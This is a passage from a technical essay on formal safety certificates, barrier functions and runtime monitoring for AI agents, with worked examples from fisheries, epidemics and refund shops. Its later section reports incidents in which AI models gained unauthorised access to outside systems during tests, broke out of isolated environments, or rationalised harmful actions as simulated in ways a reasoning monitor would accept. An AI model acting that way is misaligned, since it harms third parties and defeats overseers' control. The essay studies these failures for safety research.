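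The certificate also requires an invariant set, which the value function doesn't supply. On the grid, Abate and colleagues found one by listing every reachable state. For the rule "never fail", an invariant set that contains the start state and no failure state is enough to prove that the rule holds. The value function is useful for specifications that also require progress, such as "finish the migration without losing an order".

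Abate and colleagues leave neural-network estimates of value functions to future work. Such an estimate is much harder to check on a language model's activations than on a grid. The activations that BarrierSteer reads in Qwen2-1.5B consist of 1,536 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10^462 states. Some verification methods can cover a whole region of states at once, but they require a rule for what can follow each state. For a tool-using agent, what can follow depends on the whole language model and on any text the tools return.

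*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses an agent's logs to bound the risk of irreversible harm, without learning a score. The bound accounts for uncertainty in the logged data and holds, at a chosen confidence level, for every controller that the filter admits.

### From a learned score to a proof

To turn a learned score into a certificate for an agent, someone would have to establish three things:

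- The one-step condition holds at every state in the safe set, whatever the model proposes and whatever disturbance follows. ReGuard and BarrierSteer have only been trained and tested on samples. Silvestre and colleagues prove a condition for a whole region of states, but in an idealised transformer.
- The decoder is right. A shopping page that shows a total of $48 may or may not leave out a $10 shipping charge. As with belief states, a safe decoder returns both possibilities, and the proof must keep both out of the failure set. Pandya and colleagues describe this version but use a single estimate to keep the theory simple.
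- The failure set consists of states of the world. ReGuard's does, because its simulator reports collisions and cart totals. BarrierSteer's comes from labels on text, which can be harmless even when the agent's action is not.

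## States and safe sets for effects on society

When an agent could harm a population, a market or an institution, the failure set has to describe many people at once. Researchers have computed safe sets for two systems of this kind, fisheries and an epidemic.

### Fish stocks

The viability kernel comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book. Fisheries are a typical application because regulators want to preserve both the fish and the industry that catches them.

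*Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) considers two species, one of which eats the other. The constraint set requires a minimum stock and a minimum yearly catch of each. Suppose a is the stock of anchovy and h the stock of hake, in thousands of tonnes, and the stocks change as follows:

- next year's a = 2a − a²/1000 − ah/500 − anchovy catch;
- next year's h = 0.9h + ah/1500 − hake catch.

The terms containing ah describe hake eating anchovy. The constraints are a ≥ 300, h ≥ 100, an anchovy catch of at least 100 and a hake catch of at least 5.

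With 300 of anchovy and 200 of hake, both stocks meet their limits. But the hake eat so much anchovy that even the smallest permitted catch leaves only 600 − 90 − 120 − 100 = 290 of anchovy next year. With 100 of hake, the same catch leaves 350. The first state is therefore outside the kernel, even though it has more fish than the second, which is inside.

The kernel consists of the states that meet both stock limits now and would still meet them next year after the smallest permitted catches. From any other state, a violation within a year is unavoidable. From a state in the kernel, regulators can raise the catches until exactly 300 of anchovy and 100 of hake remain. From there, the smallest catches would leave 350 and 105 the following year, so this state is also in the kernel, and regulators can return to it every year. One pass of the elimination procedure therefore finds the whole kernel.

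*Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) gives general conditions for an explicit kernel and applies them to hake and anchovy off Peru. An exact kernel may not be obtainable for other fisheries. *Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (De Lara, Gajardo and Ramírez, 2009) computes upper and lower estimates of the kernel for Chilean sea bass and alfonsino. Regulators can rely on the lower estimate, because it contains only states from which the constraints can hold forever.

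*Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* treats the choice of constraints as a value judgement. Data on fish can't determine whether a minimum catch should protect jobs, cover the fleet's fixed costs or secure the food supply. The mathematics can show whether a set of constraints is consistent. If the present state is outside the kernel, as some states of a lake polluted by farmers are in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021), people have to give up a constraint or plan how to recover after breaking it.

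### A hospital limit in an epidemic

Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, use barrier functions to choose restrictions during the COVID-19 epidemic in the US. One of their models divides the population into susceptible (S), infected (I), hospitalised (H), recovered (R) and dead (D). The control input u ranges from 0, for no restrictions, to 1, for total isolation of infected people. The groups change at these daily rates:

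- S: −β₀(1 − u)SI/N
- I: β₀(1 − u)SI/N − (γ + λ + μ)I
- H: λI − νH
- R: γI + νH
- D: μI

N is the total population and β₀ is the transmission rate without restrictions. Infected people recover at rate γ, enter hospital at rate λ and die at rate μ, while hospital patients recover at rate ν. The researchers fitted the model to US case data and inferred u from mobility data on how long people stayed at home. The fit gave β₀ = 0.53, γ = 0.14, λ = 0.03, μ = 0.01 and ν = 0.14.

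The main requirement is H ≤ 40,000. This alone doesn't define a safe set, because with 39,000 patients in hospital and a million people infected, no restriction could prevent an overflow. The barrier method therefore adds a limit on how fast H may rise:

0.03I − 0.14H ≤ 0.018 × (40,000 − H).

The left side is the daily change in the number of patients, and the right side is 1.8% of the remaining room. With 30,000 patients, the number may rise by at most 180 a day, which allows up to 146,000 infected people. Under suitable restrictions, the states that meet both conditions form an invariant set. The control u must be at least 0.66, a cut in transmission of about two thirds, if hospitals are at the limit, admissions equal recoveries, and nearly everyone is still susceptible.

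A second barrier keeps total deaths below 400,000, and the controller applies the stricter of the two restrictions. In a simulation starting on 1 June 2020, it kept both numbers within their limits while gradually easing restrictions, whereas in reality the US had a second wave that summer.

The case data lag behind infections because people develop symptoms and get tested days after they are infected. The fitted delay was 9 days in this model and 11 in a simpler one. In mid-March, the number of infected people grew from a few thousand to over 100,000 within 11 days. Molnár and colleagues therefore have the controller predict the present state from the delayed data, and analyse how prediction errors weaken the guarantee.

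A more serious weakness is that the fit uses an N of 15 million, although the US has about 330 million people, so N is a fitted parameter rather than the actual population. This matters because infections fall without restrictions once S/N drops to 0.34, which takes about 10 million infections with the fitted N but 218 million with the real population. The two figures are hard to compare because official counts missed many infections, but a good fit to a few months of data doesn't show when it is safe to lift restrictions.

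The fishery and epidemic models both use a few totals, a rule for how those totals change, and a control input with a known effect. Neither needs to describe individual fish or patients. An agent that talks to people one at a time may have no such totals or control input.

### The boundary of a person

Suppose an agent that sells investments sends a retired teacher a message in which every sentence is true. The teacher enjoys the message, thanks the agent and moves their life savings into one risky fund. A safety specification for effects on people should at least help us decide whether this counts as harm.

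David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has suggested basing a specification on people's boundaries. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects such proposals, including the goal to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". Dalrymple hopes that a few prohibitions could make human survival very likely without a complete theory of what people value. These prohibitions would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

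The mathematics comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch divides the world into four parts:

- the viscera V, which are the inside of a living system, such as a person's organs and thoughts;
- the active boundary A, through which the system acts, as in speech and movement;
- the passive boundary P, through which the outside affects it, as in sight and touch;
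- the environment E, which is everything else.

A and P together approximate a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside. Critch measures leaks by infiltration, the information that E gives about the next values of V and A beyond what the present values of V, A and P give. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* proposes defining a boundary violation as infiltration into a human.

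For example, suppose an undetectable virus is present with probability 50%, and it alone determines whether a person is ill tomorrow. The person's present condition and perceptions contain no information about the virus, so the infiltration is one bit. Now suppose the agent chooses with equal probability between two messages, only one of which makes the teacher invest. Once the teacher has read the message, P already includes which one it was, so E adds no information and the infiltration is zero, even though the agent's choice determined what the teacher did.

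The persuasive message therefore passes the test, as would any fraud that works through words. A commenter on Lakin's post objects that knowing an attacker can hijack someone only through the permitted channel is of little help. Lakin accepts the objection and hopes a later proposal will address it.

The test also forbids some things it should allow. A surgeon's knife crosses a patient's boundary even if the patient has asked for the operation. Critch answers that a crossing is not a violation if it respects the decision rule of the system being crossed. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple uses the surgery example to explain why "boundary protocols" for consent would be better than boundaries alone, but doesn't see how to work out their mathematical details. Requiring consent would permit the operation, but also the message, because the teacher welcomed it. To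 tell good advice from manipulation, the specification would need a standard for how people ought to change their minds.

Dalrymple would extend the idea of boundaries to some degree to nations and institutions, but a commenter points out that property rights and community sovereignty depend on local law and custom. Another commenter imagines an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, and then stops. Everyone starves, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin replies that stopping would break a promise and so amount to theft, but this answer requires a theory of promises as well as boundaries. Dalrymple agrees that some things, such as clean air and water, would need separate rules.

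Infiltration is also hard to use as a barrier function. Critch defines it for complete descriptions of the world, which nobody can record, and its value depends on the probabilities of whole histories. A designer who estimated it from records in which no virus was present would find no infiltration, regardless of what a virus could do.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also launched *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme to build the tools for such proofs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds it with £59 million. The programme originally sought applications such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. In each, an AI system would control or advise on the process, and a "gatekeeper" would check its output against a mathematical model.

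The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project. It explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, so many of the necessary abilities seemed likely to arrive without the project. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. Existing projects continue, including one on supply chains for medicines.

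In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026), the programme's director, sets out its new plan. The tools should handle certificates that include barrier functions and supermartingales. Energy, transport and supply chains remain possible later applications. For epidemiology and macroeconomics, however, the goal is scientific models that people can inspect more easily, "not certified autonomy", and the check may be for consistency instead of correctness. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. These changes leave the programme with little current work on harm to society, but they are not evidence that the mathematics failed.

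The physical applications resemble the fishery. In a power grid, people appear mainly as total demand, and operators can switch generators on and off. The teacher's case doesn't reduce to totals. One kind of specification in Ammann's plan limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Applying that specification to the message would require a model of what the teacher would have done without the message.

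Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without assigning probabilities, and requiring a proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. If the set includes "invests everything after reading any message", the agent can't safely send the teacher any message. Someone would have to justify leaving that behaviour out, even though the teacher has just done it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of social phenomena can't be as rigorous as models of machines.

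Ammann wants specifications to reflect what the affected public would endorse after careful thought, and the programme funds research on how to find this out. But a persuasive message can change what people endorse. If the teacher's approval after the message counts, the agent can help make its own conduct acceptable by persuading the teacher to approve of it. A specification could use only views from before the message, but it would then ignore what people learn from good advice.

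### When people respond to the rule

A correct model of a population can become wrong because someone uses it. Unlike fish under a quota, people often notice a new rule and adapt to it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that pass a million-mile safety test. The result may no longer apply if other drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them.

The economist Robert Lucas made a general argument of this kind in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Suppose in a country where firms expect 2% inflation, unemployment is one percentage point lower in years when inflation reaches 4%, because firms mistake the higher prices for higher demand and hire more workers. The government then adopts 4% inflation as its policy. Firms come to expect it and stop making the mistake, so unemployment returns to its old level. The fitted relationship between inflation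 and unemployment was correct only under the old policy. Lucas concluded that to predict the effects of a new policy, a model must describe how people's decisions depend on the policy.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if using it changes the data it is meant to predict. An obvious response is to keep collecting data and refitting the model, and the paper studies when this process converges.

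Suppose a refund agent checks more claims when its model estimates a higher rate of false ones, and customers cheat less when they expect more checks. After each round, the designer replaces the estimate with the rate just observed. In one shop, the actual rate is 18% − 0.8 × the estimate. In another, customers react more strongly, and the rate is 22% − 1.2 × the estimate, but never below zero. An estimate of 10% would be correct in both shops.

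| Round | Estimate with the weaker reaction | Estimate with the stronger reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 12.1% |
| Long run | Settles at 10% | Alternates between 0% and 22% |

More generally, repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. At that point, the model fits the data that its own use produces. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss, the measure of error that the designer minimises, curves upwards around its minimum. The number β limits how fast the loss's slope changes when the parameters or the data change. In the shops, the loss is half the squared error, so γ and β are both 1 and the condition is ε < 1. The first shop meets it, with a sensitivity of 0.8,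 and the second doesn't, with a sensitivity of 1.2.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these assumptions fails. Neural networks usually don't meet the curvature requirement. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using older data makes refitting converge for a wider class of problems. In the second shop, averaging the observed rates from the last two rounds makes the estimate settle at 10%.

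A stable point can be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which refitting converges to the worst possible model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. That model predicts the data resulting from its own use as well as any model could, but a different model would have led people to behave in a way that produced smaller errors.

The rounds before convergence also matter for a safety certificate. In round 2, the second shop's transition rule uses a false-claim rate of 8.8%, but the actual rate under that rule is 11.4%. A loss bound based on 8.8% is false as soon as the shop starts to use it, no matter how many claims the designer has counted.

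The designer could instead treat the customers' reaction as a disturbance and prove that losses stay within the limit for any rate from 0% to 22%. *Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics* (Samadi, 2026) takes a similar approach to epidemics in connected places, using barrier functions that allow for bounded errors in the model and the measurements. In simulations, an ordinary barrier controller stayed safe when the errors were small, and the robust versions provided guarantees for larger ones. But the shop's 22% comes from past customers' reactions, and the rate could go higher if someone posts online a new way to fake a refund claim.

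## The objection that an open world has no closed dynamics to certify

Nothing in the shop's past data could have warned it of a new way to fake a refund claim. Critics of safety proofs make a similar complaint about agents in general:

1. An invariance certificate needs a transition rule that covers everything that could happen next.
2. Nobody knows such a rule for an agent that uses the internet and deals with people.
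3. So there is nothing about such an agent to certify.

A system has closed dynamics if a rule over a fixed list of variables covers everything that can change those variables. The queue had closed dynamics because its rules covered everything that could happen to it. An agent's designer cannot limit what can happen to the agent in this way.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that "Mathematical proofs work on symbol systems not on the world." Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a proof tool to show that bugs would not cause the Perseverance Mars lander's software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

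Dickson limits his conclusion to the near future. He would accept models that roughly estimate failure rates, but he objects to calling them guarantees. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich goes further in a comment that Ammann quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". Dietterich argues that a proof would require a perfect measure of our ignorance, and that such a measure is impossible.

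### Four gaps in the rule

There are four different reasons why a designer might lack the rule, and an answer to one may not help with the others.

The state space may omit variables that matter. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader imagines a program whose otherwise harmless requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, a proof would need the code of every system the program might contact. Even a designer who has the right list of variables may be unable to measure them. Dickson mentions a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

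The laws that govern an open world may be unknown. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, calls reality "partially unknown" and points out that biologists can't yet explain much of the RNA in the human body. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Steve Omohundro, a defender of safety proofs, replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience. Other commenters doubted that anyone could derive the behaviour of complicated things from it. This dispute matters little for a tool-using agent, because its designer may not know how a supplier's website handles a repeated order and couldn't learn it from particle physics.

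People react, as the refund shop's customers did, so a rule that was correct when the designer wrote it can become wrong through use.

Finally, an agent can create new actions for itself, for example by renting a server. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) lists conditions that a model must meet to represent the risk of human extinction. The agent must be able to copy itself, any limits on it must be part of the modelled world, and the model must allow for dynamics that the agent's designer didn't know about. The last condition is especially difficult for certification, because a certificate covers unknown dynamics only if its assumptions are broad enough to include them.

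### The case for proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest claim against this objection, that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They propose secure hardware that carries out an action only after checking a proof that the action meets a specification. A DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without a proof of safety. Since proofs are much easier to check than to find, an untrusted AI could search for them.

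They also argue that a system without a safety proof must have a flaw. Kurt Gödel proved that if a property doesn't follow from a set of axioms, it is false in some model of them. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find out how. This is a good argument about a machine that the axioms describe completely. But the axioms for an agent and its surroundings fit many possible worlds, and the property may be false only in worlds other than ours. For example, an office may be unable to prove that its bank will never charge a card twice, even if the bank never does.

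Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. One is to allow for errors in the model when stating the guarantee, but this covers only the errors that somebody thought to include.

Another argument is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, an agent needs to know only one way to cause harm, while someone certifying its safety has to account for every way. An agent can also correct a plan as it goes, so a successful plan isn't evidence of a complete model.

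Their third answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this hasn't solved the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". Both points are fair, because making an assumption explicit makes it easier to criticise but no more likely to be true.

Ammann, who defends the approach, concedes that it is best suited to areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable because natural language is so open. This is a large concession for language-model agents, though it leaves open whether a designer can certify something useful about an agent without modelling what its messages mean.

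### A reserve that must never run out

A designer can cover everything that could happen next without predicting which of those things will happen. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact. Similarly, a designer can allow every disturbance within a bounded range and prove safety against all of them.

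Suppose a shop's agent pays refunds from a reserve. Each day the harness can add up to r dollars from sales, and refunds take out up to d dollars. The system fails if the reserve is below zero at the end of a day.

If r is at least d, the harness can add r dollars every day, and the reserve never falls. Every reserve of zero or more is then in the viability kernel. If r is less than d, the reserve may shrink by at least d − r every day, whatever the harness does. Any reserve eventually runs out, so the kernel is empty. With r = $100, the results are:

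| Most that refunds can take in a day | Viability kernel | How long $1,000 is sure to last |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | Every reserve of $0 or more | Forever |
| $100 | Every reserve of $0 or more | Forever |
| $101 | Empty | 1,000 days |
| $110 | Empty | 100 days |
| $600 | Empty | 2 days |

Raising the assumed limit from $100 to $101 removes every state from the kernel, but a guarantee for a limited time is still possible. With a limit of $110, a reserve of $3,650 is enough for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems under this kind of guarantee for a fixed period, then shutting them down or moving them to a safe mode unless a new proof is ready by the end.

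Probabilities can also help to bound the risk. Suppose refunds take $110 from a shop's reserve on one day in ten and $50 on the others, independently of what happened before. If the harness adds $100 every day, B(x) = e^(−0.23x) is a probabilistic barrier function for a reserve of x dollars. A shop that starts with $50 has at most about a 0.001% chance of ever running out, although its worst-case kernel is empty. This bound requires that the chance of a $110 day never exceed one in ten, whatever has happened so far, which is much like the transport assumption.

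The difficult part is justifying d. If the harness limits the number of orders and the price of each, and never refunds more than the price, then d follows from its code. The largest daily total in the shop's records is not a limit, since tomorrow's could be larger. Some losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit over something the agent wrote, may have no known limit. A cautious designer will choose a high d, but if d exceeds r, nothing can be certified.

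A cautious model can also cover less than it seems to. Ammann suggests that we could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. Because it is cautious, this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. But Dickson notes that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a human cell, which the test doesn't cover.

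Bounded disturbances therefore weaken the premise that nobody knows the rule, but only where a contract, a physical limit or the harness's code supplies the bound. Within that bound, the designer doesn't need to know the laws or predict people's reactions. Bounds don't solve the problem of missing variables, though. The proof won't cover a thief who empties the reserve by some means other than refunds, however high the shop sets its refund limit.

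### A certified part of the world

A designer can also make a smaller claim, that the agent is safe inside a stated operating domain. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, develop this idea with the example of a care robot that a language model directs. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if necessary and not disturb anyone's rest. The plan has to pass three layers of checks:

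| Layer | When it checks | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | Rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | After the robot observes its surroundings, before it acts | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor |
| Functional | While the robot moves | Stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and uses a barrier function to limit the force of its arm |

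Each layer has a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. If the assumption holds, the guarantee holds with some stated probability. The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee supplies the functional layer's assumption.

If each of three guarantees holds with probability 99% for one plan, all three hold together with probability at least 3 × 0.99 − 2 = 97%, even if the failures are related. Over 20 plans, the risk of at least one failure could be as high as 60%.

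Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds back the probability of each pair of layers failing together. They present it as a lower bound on safety, but it can be too high. If all three layers fail together in 10% of runs and never fail otherwise, the agent is safe in 90% of runs, but the formula gives 100%. Such joint failures are plausible because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, several layers may rely on the same language model.

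Nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities well for a language-model agent. Bensalem and colleagues explain that the usual statistical methods assume independent observations, but each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones. If the developer replaces the model, someone has to estimate the probabilities again.

The operating domain is a set of states of the world, which can be defined by limits on the building's layout, the sensors, the time of day, who has authority and what privacy requires. The later guarantees apply only inside the domain, so in this design the operational layer has to certify that the robot is still there. It estimates the state of the world from sensor data and gives a yes-or-no verdict, which can be no more reliable than the estimate. If a nurse closes Room 15 without updating the schedule, and no sensor detects the closure, the layer will still allow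 the visit.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends choosing assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs. In the database migration, the harness can check that incoming orders don't exceed the assumed rate. It can't check the assumption that nobody else has the database password, so the company has to vouch for that and check it again whenever staff or suppliers change.

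Bensalem and colleagues list gradual changes in the world as an open problem. They want guarantees that weaken in proportion to how badly an assumption fails, instead of disappearing all at once. That requires a way to measure the distance between behaviours, and they know of none that suits the meanings of an agent's plans.

The harness also needs something safe to do once it detects that the domain no longer holds. Suppose the refund shop's domain is "refunds take at most $80 a day". If a day's refunds exceed this, the harness closes the refund service, which takes two more days. If refunds outside the domain can reach $600 a day and the harness still adds $100 a day, the reserve may fall by $500 on that day and on each of the next two, so the harness must keep at least $1,500 in reserve at all times. If refunds outside the domain are unlimited, no reserve is large enough.

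The designer therefore needs a second rule, with weaker assumptions, for the time between leaving the domain and reaching safety. Dalrymple and colleagues include such a rule in their plan for self-driving cars: a backup system takes over if a monitor detects that the main assumptions have failed. Ammann describes a related design in which the main controller only has to keep the system in states from which the backup can recover.

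Defining an operating domain may let a designer certify an agent in part of the open world even if nobody knows a rule for the whole. The guarantee is conditional, and the designer has to check by observation that the condition still holds, because a proof can't establish that.

### Certifying only the effect boundary

The spending ledger and the PocketFlow proof need a rule only for the harness, and that rule stays the same however suppliers react. Both count against the premise that a certificate needs a rule for everything that could happen next.

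Dalrymple and colleagues list other narrow targets, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI hardware that works only in certain places. One reader of Dickson's essay objects in a comment that Dickson attacks the most ambitious proposals and neglects narrower ones like these. The objection is fair, but narrower proofs establish less. As with the proof about the Mars lander's software, a proof can be correct and the system can still fail for another reason.

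Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. In response, Ammann proposes using cryptography to link each proof to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. These measures could establish which harness is running, but not effect exclusivity, which can fail for ordinary reasons.

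### Tests with an open internet connection

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

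A certificate for these tests would have been easy to write, because a model without a connection cannot reach an outside system. The proof would have been valid, but its conclusion would have been false from the first step, because the tests did have a connection and the transition rule left it out.

The mistake was also hard to notice. Anthropic described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of runs with internet access, including a January incident that Anthropic didn't find until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

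The models had evidence that the internet connection was real. One tested it at length, wrongly concluded that it led to a replica of the whole internet, and stopped only after realizing that the internet was real. Another identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A third, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with clearer evidence, the model still took harmful actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

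An agent is therefore a poor judge of whether its operating domain still holds. A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads the reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A separate program could have tried to reach an outside address before each test. A connection would have shown that the environment wasn't isolated, though a failed attempt wouldn't have proved that every address was unreachable.

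Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented these incidents, but isolation can fail in other ways. Anthropic's first report mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a certificate that assumed isolation would not have applied.

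These cases support the critics' claim that designers often lack a complete rule. But the missing variable in Anthropic's tests was one fact about a network connection, which somebody could have checked. Certifying the effect boundary still makes the problem much smaller, because the designer has to look for ways around the boundary instead of modelling everything beyond it.

### Testing a certificate while the system runs

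Some wrong assumptions become visible only after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test a probabilistic certificate while the system runs. Monitoring is useful even when the system already has a proof, because the proof depends on a transition rule and monitoring can provide evidence that the rule is wrong.

In their example, a robot starts at distance 10 from its target. At each step, it either moves 0.01 closer or slips back 0.01. In the certified model, the probability of a slip is 25%, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average and the robot is certain to arrive. In reality, a slope between distances 7 and 3, steepest at 5, makes slips more likely.

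The model allows slips, so a single slip is no evidence against it. The monitor accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with $1, and before each step it chooses how much to stake on a slip. At a stake of one half, a slip multiplies its money by 1.375 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.875. If the probability of a slip is 25%, the monitor neither gains nor loses on average, because 0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1. If slips are common enough, its money tends to grow. It raises an alarm when it has $20. At a stake of one half, that would take ten slips in a row from the start, or about 30 steps if half of them were slips.

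While the certificate's condition holds, the monitor's money is a supermartingale, whatever stakes it chooses. The argument that bounded the queue's risk therefore also bounds the risk of a false alarm. Money that starts at $1 and never rises in expectation has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long the monitor runs.

A correct alarm means that the proof no longer applies, not necessarily that the robot is in danger. If the slope raises the probability of a slip to only 30%, the robot still gets 0.004 closer to its target per step on average and will reach it.

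Giacobbe and colleagues also prove that the monitor will probably detect a violation that is large enough and lasts long enough. If slips are always at least 10 percentage points more common than the model allows, a monitor with a suitable stake has at least a 95% chance of raising an alarm within about 4,800 steps. If the excess is one percentage point, the same guarantee takes about 480,000 steps.

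They tested several monitors on simulated systems whose behaviour they had changed. The table shows results for a monitor that gives more weight to past observations from similar states, with 50 runs in each setting.

| Change to the system | Share of observations that violated the condition | Runs with an alarm | Median delay in observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building with 8% heating loss | 24.9% | 50 | 3,043 |
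| Building with 12% heating loss | 37.6% | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks with burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | none |
| Tanks with burst probability 0.45 | 11.0% | 34 | 28,507 |
| Controller weakened by 5% | 100% | 16 | not given |
| Controller weakened by 20% | 100% | 50 | 2,264 |

The monitor worked well when violations were large or frequent. With the controller weakened by 5%, the condition failed at every step, but the effect was usually too small to distinguish from chance. Across all 18 settings of this kind, the monitor raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs by comparing similar states, while one that weighted all observations equally did so in 29.7%.

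This advantage may be hard to reproduce for a language-model agent, because it requires a useful measure of how similar two states are. The delays also matter. Conversations in the customer-complaints example averaged about eight steps, so 3,000 observations would take nearly 400 of them.

### A disaster without warning

Suppose an agent's certificate leaves out an event that leads straight to disaster and has a probability of one in 100,000 at each step. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of disaster is about 9.5%. Until the event happens, everything the monitor observes fits the certified rule, so a monitor with at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm also has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm before the disaster.

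Running the monitor longer wouldn't help. The event raises the monitor's average score by at most 0.00001 per step, and detection of a violation that small is guaranteed only after about 480 billion steps, while the disaster happens after 100,000 steps on average.

The same problem arises in a milder form when the only sign of a wrong rule is the harm itself. In the customer-complaints example, removing the supervisor doubled the failure rate in strained conversations. A monitor could eventually detect this, but only by observing promises the company couldn't keep.

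Monitoring therefore weakens the premise that nobody knows the rule, but only for behaviour that repeats often enough to measure. It can reveal a gradual change, such as customers learning to cheat, before the losses become serious. The robot is easier to monitor than an agent, because each slip loses only 0.01 and the robot can slip many times without harm. An agent may send thousands of correct payments, all matching what the certificate predicted, before it sends the company's savings to a thief.
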